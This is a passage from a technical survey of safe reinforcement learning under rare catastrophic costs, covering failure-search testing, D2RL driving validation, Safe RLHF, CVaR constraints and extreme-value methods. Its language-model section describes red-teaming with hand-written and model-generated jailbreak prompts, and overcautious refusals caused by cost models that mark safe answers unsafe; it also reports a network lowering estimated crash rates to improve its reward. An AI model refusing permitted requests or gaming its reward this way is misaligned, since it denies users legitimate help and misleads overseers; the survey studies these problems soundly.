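Sampling in proportion to $f$ itself does not reduce the variance if every start carries some risk. Let $P$ be the total failure probability. Setting $\tilde p(x) = p(x)f(x)/P$ makes the sum equal to $P$, the same as under ordinary sampling. The tester sees many more failures, but an occasional failure from an apparently safe start has a very large weight, which cancels the benefit. Sampling in proportion to $f$ would be ideal if the start fully determined the outcome, since $f$ would then be 0 or 1 and equal to its own square root, but here chance events after the start matter too.

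To sample from the square-root proposal, the tester draws a start from the natural distribution, accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the agent only from accepted starts. Evaluating the predictor takes far less time than running an episode, so rejected starts add almost no time.

The proposal depends only on the relative danger of different starts, so it doesn't change if the predictor is wrong by a constant factor. This helps because weaker agents fail more often, and a predictor trained on them usually overestimates the risk. Uesato and colleagues also allow an exponent other than 1/2, to compensate for a predictor whose errors are less uniform.

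### Choosing the safest version

Uesato and colleagues then compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, even after 500,000 episodes, so a tester would have had to pick among them at random. With the predictor, the tester could quickly eliminate weak versions and choose one that was more than three times as robust.

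Uesato and colleagues ran each version of the agent for 160,000 ordinary episodes, eight million in total. They found that the failure probability had gone up and down during training, and that the last version was not the safest. They note that this would be expected if falls were too rare during training for it to reduce them effectively. The agent received a large penalty for falling but had no separate cost budget, so the experiment does not directly test a constrained method. It is still good evidence that a severe penalty has little effect when the penalised event hardly ever appears in the data.

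They suggest using their techniques to train agents under a cost constraint when violations are rare, but they did not try this. The predictor would not help much in the route example, because even the weakest version of the policy, which always takes the fast route, seldom has an accident.

### When weaker agents fail in different ways

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the failures of the final agent. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability of the form $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends only on the start and $h$ only on the agent. Weak agents fail often, so $g$ can be learned quickly from them. For a robust agent, $h$ is hard to learn, but neither the search nor the proposal depends on it.

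Real agents don't follow such a neat formula, but it seems to have been close enough in these two tasks. The estimates were checked against up to 20 million ordinary episodes, so a large group of missed failures would have shown up.

A simpler search is to rerun the agent from the exact starts that led to failures during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, down from 110,000, but it found none for one of the five agents. On the driving task, fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test, and none of them caused another crash. The final agents had learned to handle these particular cases, but the predictor could still recognise similar ones in which they failed.

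When the assumption is false, the method can be worse than random testing. Suppose early versions of a driving policy crash on ice, but the final version crashes only when the sun is low. Ice and low sun each occur on one trip in 1,000, and the final version crashes on one in ten trips with low sun, so its overall crash probability is 1 in 10,000. The predictor gives icy trips a failure probability of 0.25 and all other trips one in 100 million. With the square-root proposal, about 83% of test trips have ice, and only one test trip in 60,000 ends in a crash. A test of 15,000 trips then has a 78% chance of finding no crash, compared with 22% for random testing.

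Uesato and colleagues offer two safeguards. Their humanoid predictor gives a start a higher failure probability if its records contain no similar ones, which might have caught the low sun. They also suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone, but the second safeguard doesn't help when random testing is also too slow to find any failures.

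### Dense reinforcement learning for driving tests

A starting condition often doesn't fully describe a dangerous situation on the road, because other drivers keep making new decisions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to create danger for a self-driving car. Their method, D2RL, relies on the fact that at most moments nothing another driver does could soon cause a crash.

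In D2RL, a state is uncritical if the expected outcome is the same whatever the simulated driver does, that is, if $Q(s,a) = V(s)$ for every action $a$. Such states add only noise to the gradient, so D2RL removes them from the training data and connects each critical state directly to the next critical one. Information about a crash then reaches the manoeuvre that led to it without passing through hundreds of irrelevant steps. In practice, whether a state counts as critical depends on a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as a second.

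Feng and colleagues' proof that D2RL greatly reduces the variance relies on the same extra assumption as Liu and Feng's theorem on the curse of rarity. Adversarial manoeuvres cause the crashes, and D2RL makes them easier to learn from.

In the first experiment, a network searched for failures by controlling the eight cars nearest to the self-driving car. Every 0.1 seconds it chose one of 33 manoeuvres for each car, and it earned a reward when the self-driving car crashed. D2RL discarded 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause more crashes with D2RL, but the same learning algorithm made no progress when it used all the data.

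For risk estimation, a network learned how often one selected car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and importance weights corrected for the change. During training, an episode without a crash earned zero reward, and an episode with a crash earned a negative reward proportional to its contribution to the variance. A network trained on episodes from its own proposal can therefore improve its measured reward by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate. Feng and colleagues found that this made the estimated crash rate too low. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

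On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. D2RL needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. In other highway settings, with trips of up to 25 km, the reduction ranged from 940-fold to 2,300-fold. On the two-lane road, the self-driving car crashed in about one in 310 D2RL runs, compared with one in 6.3 million under natural conditions. Without importance weights, the estimated crash rate would have been about 20,000 times too high.

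Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They expected to need around 10,000 laps with the original traffic models, too many for a university group, so they used simplified ones. They then needed 156 and 117 laps, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million. This saving, of the order of 100,000-fold, is larger than the others but not directly comparable with them.

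All of these estimates also depend on how well the simulated traffic represents real traffic. The tests varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not conditions such as the weather. Feng and colleagues tested vehicles with fixed driving policies and left training on the generated near misses to future work.

### Training on the failures without weights

Adversarial training often omits importance weights. The simulator produces dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in reality, and the training algorithm does not adjust the costs for this difference. Nearly every batch contains violations, so the cost gradient no longer vanishes, and training does not require an estimate of how common the conditions really are.

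But the policy now has to satisfy a different constraint. In the route example, suppose the simulator raises the accident probability on the fast route to 0.1. The expected cost in the simulator, $\tilde J_C$, then has to meet the budget:

$$\tilde J_C = q \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000\,q \le 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le 0.0001.$$

The policy may take the fast route in one episode out of 10,000 instead of one in ten. Its true expected cost is then a thousandth of the budget, and it gives up 99.9% of the reward the budget allows. At this solution λ is 0.001 and the measured cost exactly equals the budget, so an engineer reading the training log would see no sign of excessive caution.

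Raising the budget by the same factor of 1,000, to 100, would correct the problem here because there is only one kind of accident. With several kinds, the right factor may differ for each. Suppose a second fast route has the same reward and true accident rate, but its accidents come from brake failures, which the simulator leaves at their natural rate. Each trip on this route has an expected cost of 1 in the simulator. With a budget of 100, the policy can take this route every time, even though its expected cost is ten times the real budget.

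The loss of reward depends on whether the policy can detect the danger in advance. Suppose accidents happen only on ice, one trip in 1,000 is icy, and the car crashes on one icy fast trip in ten. If the policy can detect ice, the true budget allows it to take the fast route on every dry trip and on 10% of icy ones, for an average reward of 0.9991. If the simulator puts ice on half of all trips without weighting them, the policy can take the fast route on only 0.02% of icy trips. It still takes the fast route on every dry trip, so its average reward in reality is 0.9990. The unweighted constraint is 500 times too strict, but it lowers the average reward by only about 0.0001.

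This may explain a result that Uesato and colleagues mention. When they trained their racing agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, its failure probability fell roughly 20-fold. The agent could observe the track ahead, so it could learn to be careful on sharp turns without driving slowly everywhere. They do not report how much reward the agent lost as a result.

Unweighted training is also easier to justify when somebody is deliberately trying to cause a failure. If someone discovers a prompt that makes a language model give dangerous instructions and publishes it, the prompt may go from one in a million to common, and an importance weight based on its earlier frequency would be far too small. Bad weather, by contrast, doesn't become more frequent because a car handles it poorly.

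### Language models and prompts chosen to cause harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined such prompts with an explicit limit on cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly under a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Safe RLHF adds a cost model, trained on separate human judgments of harm. An episode here is one answer to one prompt. Dai and colleagues wanted to require every answer to be harmless, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead, using the Lagrangian method.

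Researchers trained the model in three rounds. After the first, it handled most of the safety-related prompts from public datasets. So before each later round, they attacked the current model by hand and added the prompts that succeeded to the training prompts.

According to human labels, the starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, and the model after three rounds did so for 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model as considerably more helpful, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. Dai and colleagues credit the added prompts with part of the improvement in safety, but they did not run the later rounds without those prompts for comparison.

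The 2.45% was measured on evaluation prompts that covered 14 categories of harm and included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it does not estimate how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use. That would require knowing how often users write such prompts.

Safe RLHF avoids the vanishing gradient partly because its cost model gives every answer a score, normally positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless, so even a batch of harmless answers has a nonzero cost gradient. But harmless answers can offset harmful ones. In the later rounds, the limit on the average score was −3. If every harmless answer scored −5 and every harmful one +5, a model could give harmful answers 20% of the time and still meet this limit. The scores also come from safety labels and from rankings of which answer is more harmful, neither of which measures how much damage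 an answer could do, so an answer that could contribute to thousands of deaths does not necessarily score thousands of times higher than an insult.

Later work adapted this approach. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for multimodal models, which handle more than text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and trades off reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

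Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticise the original cost model for marking safe answers as unsafe. One reason is that it learns from comparisons, so when annotators compare two harmless answers, training raises the cost of the slightly worse one. With $k$ answers to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one example, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the answer is to call a locksmith. The original cost model gives this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while theirs gives it 0.05. Such errors could make a model overcautious even with a well-chosen budget.

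They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only when the expected cost exceeds its limit:

$$\text{maximise } J_R - \lambda \max(J_C - d,\ 0).$$

They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary prompts and jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards.

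If accidents are rare and training applied this penalty to each batch separately, the penalty would not depend on whether the policy's expected cost is within budget. In the route example, every batch with an accident exceeds the limit, so the penalty acts after every accident, even if the expected cost is well under budget. On average, this has the same effect as a fixed λ in the Lagrangian method, and a fixed λ cannot hold $q$ at 0.1. The classifier that Pandit and colleagues use gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, so the average of a batch is much more informative than it is with rare accidents.

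Other recent methods train on hostile prompts without any cost limit, so they need another way to prevent excessive refusals. *CHASE* (2026) uses only harmful prompts in its first training stage. About 800 are requests that the model already refuses, and about 800 are rewritten versions that an attacking model had used successfully. The paper leaves out harmless prompts on the grounds that the model already answers them well, so they produce almost no gradient. That is true at the start of training, but if the model later began to refuse harmless requests, those prompts would produce a useful gradient, and training would not include them.

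In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacking model and a defending model at the same time. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get a helpful answer, or a harmless request to provoke a refusal, and a judge rejects rewrites that change the meaning of the request. The defender therefore learns from unnecessary refusals as well as from harmful answers. They report that the defender became both more helpful and harder to attack. The balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the mix of prompts and on the judge's preferences, and the method sets no limit on how often harmful answers may occur.

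## Constraints on the worst outcomes instead of the average

Adversarial training changes which episodes the policy learns from. Engineers can also keep the ordinary episodes but limit the cost of the worst ones instead of the average cost of all of them. This approach looks well suited to rare catastrophes.

### Quantiles and CVaR

Choose a worst fraction α, such as 5%. The quantile $v_\alpha$ is the smallest cost that no more than a fraction α of episodes exceed:

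$$v_\alpha = \min\{x : P(C > x) \le \alpha\}.$$

CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α. If many episodes tie at the boundary, a more careful formula is necessary:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = v_\alpha + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - v_\alpha,\,0)\big].$$

A quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) warns that optimising a single quantile may therefore fail to penalise catastrophes adequately. In the route example, the 99.999th percentile of cost is zero if $q$ is at most 0.1 and 10,000 if $q$ is higher. Requiring it to be zero would permit the same policies as the budget, but the percentile is a step function of $q$, so it has no slope for training to follow. Raising the cost of an accident to a million would also not change which policies meet the requirement.

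CVaR does depend on severity. At $q = 0.5$, the quantile for the worst 5% is zero, so the CVaR is $0.5/0.05 = 10$. For any $q$, it is $20q$. A steady cost of 0.1 per episode has a CVaR of 0.1. The route policy at $q = 0.1$ has the same expected cost but a CVaR of 2, so a limit on CVaR can forbid it while allowing the steady cost.

### The gradient of CVaR

The gradient has the same form as before, except that only the cost above the quantile counts:

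$$\hat g_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max\big(C(\tau_i) - \hat v_\alpha,\,0\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\hat v_\alpha$ is the quantile of the batch. With 1,000 episodes and α = 5%, at most the 50 worst episodes contribute. At $q = 0.5$, the estimates compare as follows.

| Quantity | True value | Batch without an accident (95.1% of batches) | Batch with one accident (4.8%) |
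|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient of expected cost | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Gradient of CVaR | 5 | 0 | 100 |

In about 95% of batches, the 50 worst episodes all have zero cost, so the estimates of the CVaR and its gradient are both zero. The CVaR figures are 20 times the expected cost figures in every column, and the relative error is still 447%. If the engineers set the CVaR limit at 2, which again permits $q = 0.1$, only 99 batches without an accident still undo the rise in λ from one accident.

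Using a smaller worst fraction doesn't help. For the worst 0.1%, the true CVaR is 500, but the estimate uses only the worst episode in the batch, which is harmless in 95% of batches. Limiting CVaR can change which policies are acceptable, but it doesn't add accidents to the data.

### When the worst outcomes are equally bad

The CVaR gradient can also vanish when bad outcomes are plentiful. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in policies trained to maximise the CVaR of their return, the average of the lowest returns. They say a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return.

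If β is larger than α, the quantile equals the shared return. The estimator ignores episodes above the quantile, and all other episodes equal the quantile, so their difference from it is zero and the whole gradient vanishes. Small changes to the policy don't alter the CVaR either, because the episodes just outside the worst fraction are exactly as bad as those inside it.

A batch can still give a nonzero gradient by luck, if so few of its episodes fall in the flat part that the batch quantile lies above it. That requires a share of at most α where a share of at least β is expected. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such a batch by $e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. As long as the gradient is zero, the policy stays the same and the same bound applies to the next update. Over $n$ updates, the probability of ever escaping is therefore at most

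$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With a million updates, batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, Greenberg and colleagues put this probability below $10^{-7}$.

They demonstrate the effect in the Guarded Maze, where an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts an exponentially distributed number of points, with a mean of 32. The average deduction is 6.4 points per episode, so the short path has the best average return. In the worst 5% of episodes on that path, however, the guard deducts about 76 points on average, and the long path has the better CVaR.

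A standard CVaR method did not learn the long path. During training its agent took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never used them. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. In most updates, none of the worst episodes reached the guard or the target, and all had a return of exactly −32. At the peak, 90% of episodes ended this way.

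### Two kinds of flat region

The estimated gradient is zero both in the maze, where the worst outcomes are equally bad, and in a typical batch of the route example, where the worst sampled outcomes are equally harmless. In the maze, a larger batch makes escape from the tail barrier less likely, as the formula shows, because the true gradient is zero and the estimate becomes more accurate. In the route example, the true gradient of CVaR is 5, and a large enough batch would reveal it.

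The route example has a tail barrier if the engineers choose an extremely small worst fraction. At $q = 0.5$, accidents make up 1 in 20,000 episodes, so the worst 1 in 100,000 are all accidents and their CVaR is 10,000. The CVaR is the same for every $q$ from 0.1 to 1, so even perfect measurements would give no direction for improving the policy. A larger worst fraction removes this barrier, but each batch would still have too few accidents.

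### CeSoR: soft risk and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, has two parts. The first, soft risk, starts training on all episodes, so the optimiser can learn from successful ones, then steadily narrows the selection until only the worst fraction α remains after 80% of training. The second is a sampler based on the cross-entropy method, which learns to produce dangerous conditions more often, such as a guard who appears more often and charges a higher fee. Importance weights correct for the changed sampling, and 20% of each batch still comes from the original conditions in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy learns.

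In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when soft risk and the sampler were used together. With soft risk alone, it learned the short path, because training that starts from the average favours that path. With the sampler alone, it remained blind to success.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. CeSoR's average cost over the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the baselines'. It kept a larger distance from the car and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with a policy trained on average return. The standard CVaR method did worse than that policy even on CVaR. In a third test, where the policy rented servers to handle user requests, the standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR usually kept five and added more when requests surged.

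These are good results for a method that has to avoid overcaution, but the dangerous events were common. The leading car braked hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so this happened in about one episode in 25, or 16 episodes per batch of 400.

Soft risk does not help when a batch in the route example contains no accidents. At the start of training it uses the average over all episodes, which is also zero in such a batch. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the gradient by at least the factor α, but even this is not enough when α is 5%. If ties are broken at random, the worst 5% of route episodes contain one accident per 1,000, so 37% of batches would still have none.

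The sampler can raise the accident rate much further if engineers control the condition that causes accidents. But Greenberg and colleagues clip the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. When the simulator raises the accident probability on the fast route to 0.1, clipping increases the weight of an accident from 0.001 to 0.2. The estimated expected cost at $q = 0.5$ is then 100 instead of 0.5. An error that large may be tolerable when the goal is only a cautious policy, but not when the method must enforce a budget.

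### Learning from quantiles

CeSoR requires control over the training conditions. Luo and Delage avoid this requirement by estimating the CVaR gradient in a second way. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles within the worst fraction, so they maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \omega\,\big(\text{average of the quantiles at levels from 0 to } \alpha\big),$$

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal for every policy, so ω has no effect on which policy is best. It matters because a critic can learn quantiles from every step of every episode, including the successful ones.

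The critic predicts several quantiles of the future return from each state. To learn the quantile at level β, it raises its prediction by an amount proportional to β when the outcome is higher and lowers it by an amount proportional to $1-\beta$ when the outcome is lower. These changes balance when a fraction β of outcomes fall below the prediction. The policy update tracks a quantile level through the episode. If a step's reward is unexpectedly low, the remaining rewards must be higher to reach the same total, so the algorithm moves to a higher level for the rest of the episode.

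Luo and Delage tested the method with 20 episodes per update and ten random starts. In a maze adapted from Greenberg and colleagues, the short path crossed a square whose reward had a standard deviation of 30. Ordinary CVaR training failed because of the flat tail, while the new method quickly and reliably learned the long path. A competing method, which caps high returns so they cannot offset low ones, earned high returns but did not always find the safer path. In a lunar landing task with noisy rewards on the right side, only the new method landed on the left almost every time.

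It is unknown whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage note that ω can shrink to zero during training, after which the method has the same convergence properties as ordinary CVaR training.

This approach removes the blindness to success, but rare accidents remain a problem. In these tests, every visit to the risky area produced a noisy reward, so the critic had many examples to learn from. In the route example at $q = 0.5$, only quantiles within the worst 1 in 20,000 episodes differ from zero. Because the critic's quantile levels are evenly spaced, it would need more than 10,000 of them for even one to fall in that range, and it could learn that quantile's value only from accidents.

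### Extrapolating from moderate losses

So far, every estimate of the worst outcomes has come from the worst outcomes themselves. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, also uses losses that are large but not extreme. Its central result for this purpose is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

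$$P(C - u \le y \mid C > u) \approx 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ measures the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ describes how quickly very large excesses become rare. When ξ = 0, the distribution is exponential. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that losses have a maximum.

With estimates of σ and ξ, engineers can calculate the CVaR of a worst fraction α beyond the threshold. Let $s = P(C > u)/\alpha$. For ξ below 1,

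$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big(1 + \frac{s^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\Big),$$

which becomes $u + \sigma(1 + \ln s)$ at ξ = 0.

Suppose 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 cost more than 10, and exceed 10 by 5 on average. The engineers want the CVaR of the worst 0.1%, which is one episode per batch, but the formula uses all 50. If the excesses are exponential, the CVaR is $10 + 5(1 + \ln 50)$, or about 35. If ξ is 0.4 and the average excess is still 5, it is about 62. The estimate depends much less on any single episode, but it depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which the engineers have to infer from the same 50 episodes.

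If the threshold is low, the theorem may not be a good approximation. Raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer excesses to fit.

### Policy gradients with a fitted tail

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses this formula to train policies. Its algorithm tests how well the generalised Pareto distribution fits above each of 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles, and selects the lowest threshold from which the fit is acceptable. It then finds the gradient by changing each policy parameter slightly and recalculating the CVaR.

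In a controlled test, a single parameter set the scale of the losses, and the aim was to minimise the CVaR of the worst 0.2%. Each update used 2,000 losses, so an ordinary estimate used only the worst four. Over 50 runs, the parameter reached its best value faster with the fitted tail than with the ordinary estimate, and the advantage grew as the loss distribution's tail became heavier. These were ideal conditions for the fitted tail, because the losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly.

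A more realistic test modeled a bank that has sold a stock option and buys other assets to offset its possible losses. The policy was again a single number, the share of one type of risk to offset. The target was the worst 0.1% of outcomes. The fitted tail gave clearly smaller errors than the ordinary estimate with both 1,000 and 10,000 simulated price paths, and the difference was larger with 1,000. Neither method converged exactly to the best value, because both estimates are biased when the number of paths is limited.

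Changing one parameter at a time is impractical for a neural network because a policy with 10,000 parameters would need 10,001 sets of simulations per update. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) instead holds the chosen threshold fixed and calculates the gradient for all parameters at once by automatic differentiation, the standard technique for training neural networks.

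They trained a network with four hidden layers to offset the risk of a stock option by trading the stock on 63 days. The stock jumped sharply upwards in about one price path out of 40. The comparison policy had the same network and training data but used the ordinary CVaR estimate. Both policies targeted the worst 0.1% of losses. The table gives the losses on 100,000 new paths and on 3,000 paths selected for option payouts in the highest 0.1%.

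| Test | Ordinary CVaR estimate | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| All paths, average loss | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme payouts, average loss | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme payouts, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme payouts, largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail made almost no difference overall, but it reduced the average loss in the extreme cases by 43%. This does not directly imply a similar reduction in CVaR, because CVaR averages each policy's own worst losses, which need not occur on the paths with the highest payouts. Pérez Mendoza and Godin tracked the CVaR of the worst 0.1% during training, in four runs of each method. The fitted tail reduced it faster at first, but the two methods were about equal after 20 of the 50 passes through the data.

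The advantage in the extreme cases persisted as the number of training paths fell from 400,000 to 50,000. But even 50,000 paths include 50 in the worst 0.1%, so extreme cases were never as scarce as in a typical batch of the route example.

### A fitted tail as a constraint

The algorithm in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, called EVO, applies extreme value theory to a cost limit. It collects episodes whose cost is above average, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, and calculates a high quantile of that distribution, $z$. It then adds $z$ to the expected cost in CPO's condition:

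$$J_C + z \le d.$$

The policy therefore has to keep its expected cost below the limit by a margin, which grows when costs vary more. If the margin is at least as large as CPO's bound on how far one update can overshoot, the expected cost is guaranteed to stay within the limit after the update. EVO also fits the tail to reweighted episodes from earlier policies to reduce noise.

The tests used eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten million time steps and six random starts per method. EVO quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, while CPO exceeded the limit on one of the navigation tasks. The paper describes EVO's result as zero constraint violations, although the limit allows the robots some contact with hazards and some speeding. EVO scored best on a combined measure of return and violation rate in seven of the eight tasks, but on the four speed-limit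 tasks it scored almost the same as *Saute RL*.

EVO needed few samples for its fit. Ten were enough for good results on one task, and on another it met the limit consistently with more than 20. When a constant margin replaced the fitted one, the policy still met the limit but earned less reward.

The average cost is a convenient threshold, but the theorem describes costs above a high threshold, and the average is seldom high enough. The evidence for the fit therefore comes from the recorded costs, which the generalised Pareto distribution matched better than a normal distribution did. According to the paper, however, the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together.

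The costs in these tasks also suit EVO because a robot can break a rule at many steps of an episode, so total costs range from a few points to very many. In a quiet batch of the route example, by contrast, every episode has zero cost, so none exceeds the average and EVO has nothing to fit. Unless it has stored earlier accidents, it then takes the same step towards the fast route as CPO.

### Accidents with no milder form

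Extrapolation works if severe losses are larger versions of moderate ones. This may be true of collision damage when it rises smoothly with speed, so that data from many slow collisions can be used to estimate how common fast ones are. It is often true of financial losses too, which helps explain why option trading is a popular test.

The accident in the route example has no milder form. It costs 10,000 or it doesn't happen. Even a batch with many accidents would give no usable tail, because every excess above a threshold such as 5,000 would be identical. The estimate of ξ that Davar and colleagues use in their option test is

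$$\hat\xi = \frac{S^2 - \bar Y^2}{2S^2},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average excess and $S^2$ its variance. With identical excesses $S^2$ is zero and the formula breaks down. The theorem doesn't apply to such a distribution either, since a fixed share of the losses above the threshold lies exactly at the maximum.

Davar and colleagues return to the ordinary CVaR estimate if no threshold gives an acceptable fit, as do Pérez Mendoza and Godin. That estimate is zero in a batch with no catastrophes, so the constraint gradient vanishes again. The gradient calculation in the 2026 version also requires each loss to change smoothly with the policy's parameters. A small change in the amount of stock held changes a trading loss slightly, but a crash still costs 10,000 after a small change in $q$.

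A distribution that fits the data well can be more dangerous than no fit at all. Suppose each trip also causes some wear, with an exponentially distributed cost that averages 1. At $q = 0.5$, the worst 1 in 20,000 episodes are the accidents, and their average cost is about 10,000. In a batch without accidents, the engineers see only wear, which an exponential distribution fits perfectly. The formula then gives a CVaR of $1 + \ln 20{,}000$, or about 10.9, which is too low by a factor of about 900. No test of fit can reveal the error, because the data include no accidents.

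Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that the estimate approaches the true CVaR, but their proof assumes that losses above the threshold follow the fitted distribution exactly. They note that passing the test of fit does not establish this. For a car, engineers would have to use accident records or the mechanics of a crash to determine whether the minor losses they can measure have the same causes as the severe ones.
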